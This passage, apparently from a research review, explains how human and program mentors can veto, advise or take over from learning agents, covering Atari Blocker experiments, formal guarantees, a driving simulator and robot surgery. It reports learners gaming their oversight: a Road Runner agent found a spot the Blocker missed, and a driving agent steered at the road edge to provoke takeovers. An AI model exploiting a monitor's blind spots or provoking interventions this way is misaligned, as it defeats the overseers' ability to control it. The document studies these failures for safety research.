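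A perfect score on a safety test shows only that a program avoids the failures in the test. For any other failure, people have to rely on the mentor's general habits. Cohen and Hutter's "pessimistic" learner depends on such habits. It plans for the worst case among the explanations it finds plausible, and if it is pessimistic enough, it will probably never be the first to cause a given kind of event. This works without anyone describing the event beforehand, but people still have to trust the mentor not to cause it.

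A human expert probably has an advantage here. A pilot who smells smoke will treat it as a problem even if her instructions don't mention it, whereas an autopilot may have no way to detect it.

### Avoiding a danger and recognising it

Many people have never mixed bleach with an ammonia-based cleaner. Some know that the mixture gives off toxic gas, and others have never had a reason to try it. All of them have a perfect record, but if a household robot asked for permission to mix the cleaners, only those who knew about the gas would refuse.

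This is why Cohen and colleagues doubt that a mentor can block every dangerous action in a complex environment. The problem is worst for long sequences of actions. With four possible moves at each step, there are about a trillion sequences of 20 moves, and a mentor with settled habits will perform only a tiny fraction of them. The learner is searching for reward and doesn't share those habits, so it may begin a sequence that the mentor has no experience judging.

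Someone can also recognise a danger without being able to do the task safely. A passenger who has never learned to drive can see that the car is heading for a pedestrian.

So different mentors need different tests. A long record of safe flights is good evidence that a pilot avoids danger when she flies. To find out whether she would recognise danger in someone else's plans, an examiner has to show her dangerous plans, including some that look harmless, and see which ones she rejects.

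### Acting, advising and vetoing

A mentor who acts, like Mentee's, has to avoid danger from whatever situation it takes over in. It doesn't need to understand the learner's plans, and it can even be unaware of the danger, like the people who never had a reason to mix the cleaners. But the protection lasts only while the mentor is in control, and Mentee acts alone most of the time.

An adviser leaves the choice to the learner. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, write that expert advice can dramatically improve learning, and they look for ways to give it that don't depend on the learner's internal workings. Cohen and colleagues mention another approach, in which a person adjusts the learner's estimates of how good its actions are. An adviser must know which actions are better, and this takes more skill than knowing which are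 safe. A learner can correct some bad advice from its own experience, but it can also ignore good advice, so an adviser alone is a poor safeguard against irreversible harm.

A mentor with a veto watches every step and overrides only the dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues compare this to keyhole surgery. With such a mentor, Mentee would have avoided the detours away from reward dispensers. This mentor doesn't have to be good at the task, and the learner is free to find better ways of doing it.

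The mentor has to recognise every dangerous action in time to veto it. Refusing when in doubt makes sense, because an unnecessary veto loses only some reward, while a missed one may lose all of it. But a mentor who refuses everything unfamiliar stops the learner from finding anything new. A veto is also useless once every action available to the learner is bad.

### Blocking actions in Atari games

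Saunders and colleagues tested vetoing on three Atari games. Losing a video game does no real harm, so they had to declare certain outcomes catastrophic, and they chose only locally avoidable ones. The catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the learner's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner.

The experiment had three stages:

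1. For the first 4.5 hours of training, Saunders or Sastry watched every frame of the slowed-down game. Whenever the learner was about to take a catastrophic action, the overseer substituted a safe one and the learner received a penalty.
2. They trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the overseer's decisions. They set it to block an action even on fairly weak suspicion, because they preferred unnecessary vetoes to missed catastrophes.
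3. The Blocker took over from the human for another 12 to 24 hours, with the game at normal speed.

Without oversight, the learners caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With it, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when Saunders and colleagues tried it on other learners, including one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, however, oversight only reduced deaths, from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000.

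They also tested giving the learner the penalties without the blocking, which is closer to advice than to a veto. In Pong and Road Runner, they made the penalty larger than anything the learner could earn in a whole game, so a catastrophe could never bring a net gain. The learners became much safer but never stopped causing catastrophes altogether.

A neural network can forget old lessons as it learns new ones, so the learner in Pong had to cause a catastrophe every so often to relearn how bad it was. To check this, Saunders and colleagues counted how often a learner protected by the Blocker still attempted a catastrophe, and found about 12 attempts per 1,000 games. When they stopped its learning but kept the randomness in its choices, the rate fell to about three per 1,000. When they also removed the randomness, the attempts stopped. A mentor with a veto therefore can't leave on the assumption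 that the learner has understood the danger.

The first Road Runner Blocker stopped the learner's usual way of dying for points, and for a long time deaths were rare. After 16 million frames, the learner found another way, running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. This position looked unlike the others, which presumably confused the Blocker. Deaths rose almost to the level without oversight. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it, which reduced the death rate by a factor of 20.

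Some of the trouble came from human error, but the rest is what Cohen and colleagues would expect. A sensible human player would never wait in that corner to be caught, and the Blocker, which had been trained on human vetoes, did not detect the danger when the learner went there. The learner was searching for reward, and one of the Blocker's mistakes happened to yield more of it, so no intention to deceive was needed.

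Human time was the other problem. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

C = t · ρ · N

where t is the time a person needs to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each one that shows a catastrophic action, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which makes about four and a half hours.

This took little human time only because the learner entered the forbidden zone so often. Once it had learned to avoid the zone most of the time, ρ rose to about 100,000. At that rate from the start, the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of watching. In a harder game, Montezuma's Revenge, a learner might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges it could fall from, and a person would have to watch for at least a year. Saunders and colleagues call constant human oversight "prohibitively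 expensive for current algorithms" in a shorter conference version of the paper.

These figures are from 2017, and a learner that needs fewer frames would reach the dangerous places sooner. But it might also stop attempting catastrophic actions sooner, so the overseer would see fewer examples per hour. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the human could rest whenever the learner is far from danger. This is safe only if the program that calls the human back never misses a new danger, so the problem of recognizing danger remains.

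The experiments by Saunders and colleagues are good evidence that people can veto sudden, obvious failures and that a program can learn to do it for them. The experiments left out slow damage and catastrophes that need action well in advance, so they provide no evidence about either.

### Later work

Later researchers have combined vetoes with other kinds of human help and divided the mentor's work between people and programs. *Parenting* adds human intervention to a method that learns from people's preferences, and demonstrates the combination in small grid worlds. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes a system by Hilleli and El-Yaniv in which one program learns from people to detect unsafe states. When it detects one, a second program, trained on human demonstrations of the task, takes control. People can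 therefore test the first program on whether it recognises danger and the second on whether it acts safely after a handover.

Much of the recent work is about robots that handle objects. In simulated tests, *GAINS* (2026) lets people decide when to intervene but uses trained programs to make the corrections, because the programs are more consistent. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier method, RLIF, that treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward. The correction then doesn't have to be close to the best action, so RLIF can use a mentor who is good at noticing trouble but mediocre at fixing it.

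New evidence suggests that keeping a learner close to its mentor's behaviour can make it perform worse on some tasks. The method in *ReF-HIL* (2026) limits how far the learner's actions may stray from human ones. This limit raised the success rate on four of five robot tasks, by up to 18.3 percentage points. On the fifth, assembling gears, removing the limit raised the success rate from 95% to 100% and cut the time needed by about half. The paper suggests that such a limit can hold a learner back when the task needs only small adjustments and the human corrections are inconsistent.

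*UniIntervene* (2026) lets a program decide when to intervene. The program steps in when the robot has made no real progress for some time, and steers it back to a more promising position. This suits a robot that is stuck, but would be a poor guard against one making rapid progress towards something harmful. *UniIntervene++* also lets a program decide when to intervene, what to do and when to hand control back, but keeps a human ready to take over for safety.

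## What do the proofs assume about the mentor?

Unlike an experiment, a proof can cover situations that nobody has tried, but only for a mentor who meets its assumptions. Mentee's theorems don't guarantee that the learner avoids traps, but three other results offer stronger guarantees. Cohen and Hutter assume almost nothing about the mentor and prove that their learner will probably never be the first to cause a given kind of harm. Kosoy assumes a mentor who never makes a fatal mistake and proves that her learner approaches the best possible policy. Plaut and colleagues allow the mentor to have faults and prove that their learner does about as well as that mentor would have done.

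### Planning for the worst plausible world

Mentee averages over every environment it considers possible. The pessimistic learner of Cohen and Hutter ranks the environments by probability and keeps the most probable ones, just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to more than a fixed share β. It then chooses the policy π that maximises

min V_ν^π, taken over the environments ν that it has kept

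where V_ν^π is the value of π in environment ν. In other words, it picks the plan with the best worst case. A larger β makes it more pessimistic, because it has to take more environments into account.

Suppose a delivery robot can take its usual road or a new shortcut. It considers three environments possible, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The usual road has a value of 0.5 in all of them. The shortcut has a value of 0.9 in the first, 0.8 in the second and 0 in the third, where it ends in a bog. The average value of the shortcut is 0.78, so Mentee would take it. A pessimistic robot with a β of 0.8 would also take it, since it ignores the environment with the bog. With a β of 0.95, the robot has to consider the bog and stays on the usual road.

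Without a mentor, that robot would never find out whether the bog exists. At each step it randomly draws one environment and one possible mentor policy according to its current beliefs, then calculates the policy's value in that environment. It defers if this value exceeds the worst-case value of its own best plan by more than a random margin between 0 and 2. If the robot is sure that its mentor would take the shortcut, it defers about one time in six. It also defers whenever all its plans have a worst-case value of zero.

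If the mentor takes the shortcut and arrives safely, the robot can rule out the bog and use the shortcut by itself from then on. Cohen and Hutter prove that, like Mentee, this learner does at least as well as the mentor in the long run, and that its probability of deferring goes to zero. They assume that the actual rewards never fall below some fixed positive amount, so the learner never receives a reward of zero, though it thinks one is possible.

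### The precedent theorem

The safety result concerns events that have never happened before. An event can be anything that a program could detect from the history and the next action, within limits on time and memory that the designer sets in advance. For any such event E,

P(the learner is ever the first to cause E) ≤ (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ))

Here w(μ) is the prior probability the learner assigns to the true environment μ, and c_E is a positive constant that depends on the event. As β approaches 1, the risk goes to zero. This guarantee covers the learner's whole lifetime, and nobody has to describe the event or even recognise it when it happens.

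To prove this, Cohen and Hutter imagine an environment μ_E that is identical to the true one until E happens and gives a reward of zero forever after. The constant c_E is the prior probability of μ_E divided by that of the true environment. Until E happens, both environments predict the same observations, so μ_E stays c_E times as probable as the true environment. If β is close enough to 1, the learner therefore always keeps μ_E among the environments it considers. An action that would cause E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the learner picks a different action or, if every action is that bad, defers to the mentor.

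The proof also has to allow for misleading evidence, which could make both the true environment and μ_E look improbable. But the chance that the true environment's probability ever falls to a given fraction of its starting value is at most that fraction. For example, it has at most a one in a hundred chance of ever falling to a hundredth of its starting value.

The theorem can require a great deal of pessimism. Suppose the true environment has a prior probability of 1% and μ_E is a tenth as probable. To keep the risk of causing E below 1%, the designer needs a β of 0.99999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose all the actions at first, so that the learner has good evidence about its environment before it begins to act. If this raises the probability of the true environment to 50%, a β of 0.9995 is enough. But the designer can't calculate c_E for a failure that nobody has thought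 of, so can't know whether a given β is high enough to prevent it.

### How a mentor's mistake becomes a precedent

Cohen and Hutter assume only that the mentor's policy is one of those the learner considers possible. A reckless mentor can meet this condition. The theorem still holds for such a mentor, since it only limits what the learner is the first to do, but it offers little protection.

A mentor's mistake can do lasting damage even if it causes no harm at the time. Suppose nobody has ever driven the delivery robot across a certain railway line. The robot won't be the first to try, because in one of the environments it considers possible, its reward drops to zero forever after a crossing. Then the mentor, in a hurry, drives the robot across. No train comes, and the robot goes on earning reward. This rules out the environment that had kept the robot away from the line, so it may now cross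 whenever that saves time. If there is a 1% chance of meeting a train on each crossing, the robot has about a 40% chance of meeting one within 50 crossings.

The theorem still gives some protection, because a second crossing is also an event that has never happened, as is a first crossing at night, and the theorem applies to each with its own constant. But the probabilities of the imagined environments in which disaster happens only at the second crossing, only at the third, and so on must add up to at most 1. For any fixed β, the theorem can therefore guarantee caution about only a limited number of them, and each uneventful crossing uses one up.

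Cohen and Hutter also show that a sufficiently pessimistic learner will probably never take an action that the mentor has no chance of taking. Zero probability is a natural assumption for a program with a hard-coded rule against the action. But a person can slip, and if there is even a one-in-a-million chance that she presses the wrong button, this result doesn't cover that button. The precedent theorem still covers it until she presses it.

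Having more mentors doesn't solve this. Ebtekar and Cohen's learner, a simpler successor to the pessimistic one, can have several. It considers it possible to receive a reward as low as some large negative number −L, although the actual rewards lie between 0 and 1. Once it regularly gets good rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and a lot to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value drops to −1 or below, and also at random times so that it can learn. Eventually, at almost all steps, it does at least about as well as its best mentor. But its safety guarantee covers only things that none of the mentors has done, so one careless mentor can exclude a dangerous action from the guarantee by taking it.

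### A mentor whose actions prove what is safe

Kosoy makes much stronger assumptions. Her mentor must be "ε-sane", which means that in every state

- it takes only actions that preserve the reward attainable in the long run, so it never enters a trap; and
- it has a probability greater than ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run.

The learner knows the reward of each state, but not how its actions lead from one state to another. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the environment works and how the mentor behaves in it. In every hypothesis, the mentor is ε-sane for that environment. The mentor's choices therefore give the learner evidence about the environment, which they don't do for Mentee.

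Kosoy's learner treats an action as safe if the mentor has some chance of taking it under every hypothesis still on the list. One of these hypotheses is true, and the mentor takes only safe actions, so the action must be safe.

This solves her example, in which one of two actions leads to a trap. Under one hypothesis, action a is safe and the mentor takes it. Under the other, the same is true of b. Neither action passes the test at first, so the learner defers to the mentor. If the mentor takes a, that single deferral rules out the hypothesis that a leads to the trap, and the learner can take a by itself forever.

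In larger problems, the learner works in intervals. At the start of each one, it picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each step it checks whether the action is safe, and defers to the mentor if it can't be sure. It also discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a cut-off, because otherwise a single far-fetched hypothesis could make it defer forever. The chance that it discards the true hypothesis is less than the cut-off multiplied by the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses and a cut-off of one in 10,000, it is less than 1%.

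The number of deferrals is limited for much the same reason as Mentee's. The learner defers when its hypotheses disagree about what the mentor might do, so watching the mentor always teaches it something, and with N hypotheses it can learn at most ln N in total. The expected number of deferrals is therefore at most a constant times

ln N / (ε · cut-off)

The bound is generous. With 100 hypotheses, the same cut-off and an ε of 0.1, it comes to about a million deferrals.

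Kosoy then chooses the cut-off and the length of the intervals to suit how far ahead the learner plans, which is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps for a discount factor γ. The bound on the learner's average regret per step, measured against the optimal policy and not the mentor's, is proportional to (1 − γ)^(1/4). The number of deferrals grows roughly as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the learner plans 10,000 times further ahead, it may need about ten times as many deferrals, while the bound on its average regret falls to a tenth.

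The mentor can still be very bad at the task. If an agent must choose among several safe buttons, a mentor that presses them at random is ε-sane as long as ε is less than one divided by the number of buttons. A learner that always deferred to this mentor would never improve, but Kosoy's learner finds the best button. It defers more often when the mentor is weaker. With four actions, lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.001 makes the bound on deferrals about 25 times as large.

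A mentor who takes even one unsafe action invalidates the proof, because every hypothesis on the list is then wrong about the mentor. If the action leads straight into a trap, the harm can't be undone. It may be worse in the long run if the mentor comes to no harm, as with the railway line. After a single lucky crossing, the learner rules out every hypothesis under which crossing is unsafe, because those hypotheses imply that a sane mentor would never have crossed. The pessimistic learner would still have some reason to hesitate before the second crossing.

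A mentor can also break the other condition by being too cautious. Suppose the best way to drive a certain route includes overtaking slow lorries, and the mentor never overtakes. Each time the learner is behind a lorry and defers to the mentor, and the mentor doesn't overtake, the learner assigns less probability to the hypotheses under which overtaking is best, because under those hypotheses the mentor should sometimes overtake. The learner may conclude that overtaking is a bad idea, which slows it down but doesn't put it in danger.

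### Matching an imperfect mentor

Plaut and colleagues require neither condition. They define regret as

E[total reward of the mentor over T steps] − E[total reward of the learner over T steps]

where each starts from the same state and then goes its own way. This is stricter than Mentee's standard, which compares the two only from wherever the learner has ended up. If the mentor would have reached a state with a reward of 1 forever and the learner falls into a trap with a reward of 0 on its first move, the learner's regret is T − 1.

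The learner can ask the mentor at any step what it would do in the present state. It ignores its own rewards and learns only from the answers. In real life it will hardly ever see exactly the same state twice, so it has to apply what it learned in one state to similar ones. Plaut and colleagues assume that it can, and call this local generalization. If μ(s, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action a in state s, and π^m(s) is the mentor's action there, then for any two states s and s′

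|μ(s, π^m(s)) − μ(s, π^m(s′))| ≤ L · (distance between s and s′)

for some constant L. Taking the mentor's action for a similar state is almost as safe as taking its action for this one. For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot in the same place probably call for the same treatment. If the risk of cancer jumped at exactly 3 mm, the assumption would fail, unless the system measured distance in a way that counted the two spots as very different.

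At each step, an algorithm predicts what the mentor would do. The learner acts on the prediction if the mentor has already given the same answer for a nearby state. Otherwise, it treats the state as unfamiliar and asks the mentor. Under this rule, a wrong prediction can do little harm. If L is 0.5 and the nearby state is 0.01 away, a wrong prediction adds at most 0.005 to the chance of catastrophe. The learner also asks at random from time to time, which makes wrong predictions rarer.

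Regret and the number of questions both grow no faster than about

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of dimensions, meaning how many numbers it takes to describe a state. The exponent is below 1, so average regret and the rate of asking both go to zero. With many dimensions, though, they do so extremely slowly. Leaving constants aside, over a million steps the learner asks about 3% of the time if n is 1, 53% if n is 10 and 93% if n is 100. With ten dimensions it would take 10^44 steps to bring the rate down to 1%.

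The learner needs an answer from the mentor near every state it might visit. Spacing answers a tenth of the way apart takes about ten answers along a line, but about ten billion in ten dimensions. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest giving the learner recorded examples at the start so that it doesn't have to ask about everything. The learner must also measure the distance between states perfectly to know when it is on unfamiliar ground, and nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

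The safety part of the proof comes from *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, an earlier paper by Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell. It multiplies the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step instead of adding up rewards, because a learner has to survive every step. A low average risk isn't enough. For example, a risk of 1/√T at each of T steps goes to zero as T grows, but with 10,000 steps it is 1% per step, and the learner has almost no chance of surviving them all. The three researchers therefore require the difference between the mentor's overall chance of survival and the learner's to go to zero.

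There is also a proof that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any learner either keeps asking for help at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The learner therefore has to know in advance that the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn from examples. A safe mentor can still be unsuitable if the learner can't learn to predict what it will do.

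The results still hold if the mentor has consistent faults, because the learner is judged against the mentor. If the mentor would cause a catastrophe in 5% of long runs, a learner that does the same has no regret. Occasional slips, however, violate the proof's assumption that the mentor always gives the same answer in the same state. If a tired mentor gives a wrong answer once, the learner stores it as a good example and may act on it in every nearby state.

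### The assumptions compared

| | Must all the mentor's actions be safe? | Must it have some chance of acting optimally? | Which states can there be? | What does the learner match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter | No, but the learner may repeat what the mentor has done | No | Any, and they need never repeat | The mentor, from the learner's present position |
| Kosoy | Yes, in every state | Yes, more than ε in every state | A finite number | The optimal policy |
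| Plaut and colleagues | No, but the learner may be as unsafe as the mentor | No | Infinitely many, with a known distance between them | The mentor, from the same starting state |

The mentor is a policy in all of these proofs, and none of them depends on whether it is human. Cohen and Hutter write that the mentor could be a person or a policy that people know to be safe. Kosoy has human advisors in mind, and Plaut and colleagues give the examples of a doctor who oversees robot surgeons and a backup driver in an autonomous car. But the theorems would also hold for a program that chose the same actions with the same probabilities.

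Each proof assumes that the mentor behaves like a particular kind of policy. Cohen and Hutter assume the least, since their mentor may act at random, with probabilities that depend on the whole history. This can include a person who gets more careless as a shift goes on. Kosoy's mentor may also act at random, but its probabilities can depend only on the present state. Plaut and colleagues require a mentor that always takes the same action in the same state, which is easy for many programs and hard for people.

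Some other methods do need a program. Plaut and colleagues describe earlier work in which the learner knows a fully safe policy from the start and researchers periodically reset the learner. A person can't provide such a policy. A surgeon, for example, can show what she would do in the present case but can't hand over her whole policy. For learning in episodes, *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) proves that its learner satisfies a safety constraint throughout learning while its total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

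### How small risks add up

In practice no mentor is perfectly safe. If the mentor has a chance p of causing a disaster at each step it controls, and these chances are independent, then the chance of at least one disaster in D deferrals is

1 − (1 − p)^D

Mentee deferred on about 6.7% of its steps in the gridworld experiment, or 670 in 10,000. If p is 0.0001, the chance that the mentor causes a disaster during those deferrals is about 6.5%, compared with about 63% if it controlled all 10,000 steps. Deferring less therefore greatly reduces the risk from the mentor, though the learner's own mistakes add to the overall risk. To keep the chance of a mentor-caused disaster below 1% over 10,000 deferrals, the mentor's risk per step could be no more than about one in a million.

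Even if the chances aren't independent, the total can't exceed D times p, which is 6.7% for the 670 deferrals. A bigger worry is that p is probably higher after a handover than the mentor's ordinary record suggests.

It may seem that the total must stay small if the probability of deferring goes to zero. It need not. What counts is the sum of the probabilities over all steps, and this can grow without limit even while each one shrinks to nothing. Three schedules show the difference:

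| Probability of deferring at step t | Expected deferrals in 1,000 steps | In a million steps | In a billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t² | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1/t | 7.5 | 14.4 | 21.3 |
| 1/t^(1/3) | 149 | 15,000 | 1.5 million |

Under 1/t², the learner eventually stops deferring. Under the other two schedules it never stops, so a mentor with any fixed risk per deferral is certain to cause a disaster at some point. The schedule affects how quickly the risk builds up. If p is 0.0001, the total risk is only 0.2% after a billion steps under 1/t, but about 78% after a million steps under 1/t^(1/3).

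Mentee's theorems don't establish whether its deferral probabilities have a finite sum. They show that the squares of certain terms in the deferral probability have a finite sum, but the terms themselves could still have an infinite sum, as 1/t does. For the pessimistic learner, Cohen and Hutter prove only that the deferral probability goes to zero.

In Ebtekar and Cohen's proof, a period under a mentor starts at step t with probability 1/t^(1/3), and each period lasts many steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a period that starts around the millionth step lasts about 230 steps, and mentors still control about 70% of steps at that point. Around the billionth step, they control about 26%. The share approaches zero, but a mentor has to be safe over hundreds of millions of steps while it falls.

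Plaut and colleagues' learner asks the mentor roughly 32,000 questions in a million steps, even when a single number describes each state. If each answer had a 0.0001 chance of being fatal, the chance of at least one fatal answer would be about 96%. That risk wouldn't violate the guarantee, because the same mentor acting alone for a million steps would almost certainly cause a disaster too.

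## How well do human experts serve as mentors?

The proofs apply equally to a person and a program if both meet the assumptions. In practice, people differ from programs in what they know, how quickly they react and how long they can concentrate, and these differences affect how safe they are as mentors.

### What people can offer

The strongest argument for a human mentor is that people know far more about a task than anyone can write down. A good driver, for example, overtakes, gives way, brakes in an emergency and negotiates with other drivers. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) consider it intractable to design a reward that would produce all of this. A human mentor makes such a reward unnecessary. Their learner received no reward from its environment and learned only from what the person did.

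People can also recognise dangers that a system's designers left out. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes such a case. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software could not predict that someone would cross the road away from a crosswalk. Uber's human operators knew from their training that people did this, and they told investigators that they occasionally saw it happen.

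A person can also stop when something looks wrong and ask a colleague. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes recording operations on pig gallbladders to train a surgical robot. The researchers set aside about 10% of the organs because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery crossing the bile duct. A program trained only on normal organs might have continued with the operation.

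Human mentors can be held to account, which gives them a reason to be careful, but only if somebody checks on them. The operator in the Tempe crash told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the impact. The tablet's data contradicted her, and her phone's records showed that she had been streaming a video for the whole trip. Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings.

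### Learning to drive with a human at the wheel

Li and colleagues tested human mentoring in a driving simulator. A person sat at a steering wheel and watched the learner drive. When the person saw danger ahead, they pressed a paddle, took control and drove until it had passed.

Their method, HACO (Human-AI Copilot Optimization), taught the learner to prefer the person's action to its own wherever the person had taken over. It encouraged the learner to vary its behaviour as long as the person didn't object. It also penalised the learner at the start of each takeover, so that the learner would need fewer over time.

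Training took about 50 minutes, and the person drove for about 28% of the steps. The learner then drove alone through 50 new road scenes and reached its destination on 83% of trips, compared with 98% for a human driver. These are some of the methods that Li and colleagues compared:

| Method | Training steps | Collisions in training | Collisions per 1,000 steps | Success on new roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
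| HACO, with a human | 30,000 | 30 | 1.0 | 83% |
| HG-DAgger, which copies the human's corrections | 50,000 | 38 | 0.8 | 4% |
| IWR, which copies them and gives them extra weight | 50,000 | 77 | 1.5 | 64% |
| SAC, learning from reward with a limit on collisions | 1 million | 1,840 | 1.8 | 73% |
| SAC, learning from reward with a penalty for collisions | 1 million | 2,760 | 2.8 | 82% |
| PPO, learning from reward with a penalty for collisions | 1 million | 24,340 | 24.3 | 69% |

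HACO had far fewer collisions than the learners without a human, but most of the difference comes from its shorter training. Per step, the other learners collided about two to 24 times as often. Shorter training is still a benefit, since it gives a learner less time to do damage. But HACO had 30 collisions in 50 minutes, or one every 100 seconds, with a person at the wheel the whole time. Some of these may have been minor, because hitting a traffic cone counted as much as hitting a car. The human driver also had about one collision every six trips when driving alone.

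The table also shows that results depend heavily on the learner. HG-DAgger had the same kind of human protection as HACO and about as few collisions per step, but it learned almost nothing. These comparisons are rough because each experiment involved only one person, and Li and colleagues ran HACO three times but the other two human-supervised methods only once each.

Human mentors react late, which caused a problem that the researchers hadn't had to solve in an earlier project with a trained program as the mentor. Suppose the learner drifts towards the edge of the road and then starts to steer back, and only then does the person press the paddle. A fixed penalty for the takeover punishes the learner for steering back. When Li and colleagues tried a fixed penalty, the learner ended up staying at the starting point and not driving at all. Their solution was to set the penalty at

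1 − cos(angle between the learner's action and the person's)

where each action is a vector that combines steering with acceleration or braking. If the person steers the same way as the learner, the penalty is close to zero, so a late takeover does less harm.

The learner could also exploit its mentor. When takeovers carried no penalty, it learned to drive straight at the edge of the road, which made the mentor take over. The method had taught it to value whatever the mentor did next. It failed every test once the mentor was gone.

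The way the person intervened also mattered. With fewer, longer takeovers, the success rate in a single run was 40%, about half the rate with frequent short ones. Because people usually rescued the car by slowing it down, the learner drove too cautiously and gave way too often at junctions. It had learned from how its mentor drove in emergencies, which may be quite different from how that person normally drives.

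### Does skill at a task make someone a good mentor?

Much of the later work is on robots that handle objects. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), a survey of the field, describes methods that replace full demonstrations of a task with short corrections at the points where a robot is most likely to fail. This saves human effort, but people may be worse at giving these corrections than at demonstrating the whole task.

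In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) asked eight people who were used to controlling robots remotely to supervise a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks. The participants took over when they thought the arm was failing or making too little progress. They controlled the arm for about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 steps in the 24 training runs.

To judge the corrections, the researchers trained a reference program for each task and used it to estimate how long the task would take after any given action. They scored each human action as

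(steps to the goal after the person's action) / (steps to the goal after the best action)

A perfect action scores 1. People's demonstrations averaged 1.91 and their corrections 3.16. If the best action would lead to the goal in ten steps, a typical demonstration action would take about 19 and a typical correction about 32. About 30% of the takeovers left the arm further from the goal. The person's action was better than the robot's own in only 52% to 70% of corrections.

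People correcting a robot face a situation they didn't create, and they may not know what the robot was about to do. Teegavarapu and colleagues point out that a task can have several good solutions. If the robot is about to grasp an object from the left and the person prefers the right, a skilled correction may undo useful work. The controls may also have contributed, since participants could only move the robot's hand and open or close its gripper.

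This is good evidence that someone can be better at performing a task than at correcting a learner. But the score measures speed, not safety. Backing away from a fragile object would count as lost progress, although it may be a mentor's best move. The score also depends on the reference program's estimates, which may be less accurate in the unusual positions where people took over.

The timing of the takeovers is also a concern. Participants usually stepped in after the robot had made no progress for a while, and a single bad action did not reliably predict a takeover. A mentor who waits for a robot to get stuck, like the program in *UniIntervene*, offers little protection against accidents that happen quickly. However, the robot arm was simulated, and people might step in sooner if something could really break.

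Takeovers can also be physically awkward. *ROVE* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, cites experiments in which a mismatch at the moment of takeover made a robot's arm and hand jump abruptly and perform worse afterwards. Its method treats human corrections as a mixture of good and bad.

A learner can still benefit from such corrections if it doesn't have to copy them closely. Teegavarapu and colleagues give their learner a small bonus for the steps that a person controls, which encourages it to explore nearby actions. The bonus doesn't raise the estimated value of the situations that came before the takeover. If it did, the learner might learn to get into trouble so that a person would take over, like the car that headed for the edge of the road.

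A two-armed robot trained this way had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. It succeeded in half of its 30 attempts, after 17 human takeovers during training. A robot that combined ordinary reinforcement learning with copying the corrections never completed the task, despite 36 takeovers. *OHP-RL* (2026) also uses human interventions to guide the learner rather than as examples to copy. With these methods, a mentor's corrections don't need to be as efficient, but they still have to be safe because the robot carries them out.

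### Teaching a robot to operate

Surgery is one of the tasks for which Cohen and colleagues suggest an expert mentor. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to perform part of a gallbladder removal. In 17 steps, the robot places three clips on the bile duct and three on the artery, and cuts each between its clips. One program uses the camera images to select an instruction in words, such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a second program turns the instruction into movements.

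Axel Krieger, one of the researchers, explained in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that this kind of training lets a robot learn by watching expert surgeons. But Hansen and colleagues report that the recordings the robot learned from were made by two research assistants with no clinical role, whom a surgical resident with long experience of the operation had trained. So a mentor for a narrow, standard procedure may not have to be an expert. An expert's judgement would probably matter more with the unusual organs that the team set aside.

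The assistants recorded over 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders, about 20 hours in total, or about four seconds each. To repeat a movement many times on the same organ, they used non-locking clips and stopped short of closing the scissors until the final repetition.

They also prepared the robot for its own mistakes by deliberately starting some recordings with an instrument in the wrong place and showing how to recover. A mentor who only demonstrates good surgery never shows this, because a good surgeon rarely gets into such positions. Krieger said the hardest part of the project was getting the right training data, and that the team had to anticipate how the robot might fail. The method therefore gives the mentor practice at handovers, but only for mistakes the team has thought of.

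Kim and colleagues tested the robot on eight gallbladders it hadn't seen before. It completed every step on all eight and corrected its own errors without anyone taking over. This is impressive, but eight is a small sample. A robot that failed on 31% of gallbladders would still succeed on all eight about one time in 20.

The conditions were also much easier than in a hospital. The organs were outside the body, so the robot didn't have to cope with bleeding or breathing. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the work, people loaded the clips and changed the tools, and the robot was nearly 41% slower than the one surgeon it was compared with. Krieger said the team ran it slowly so they could intervene.

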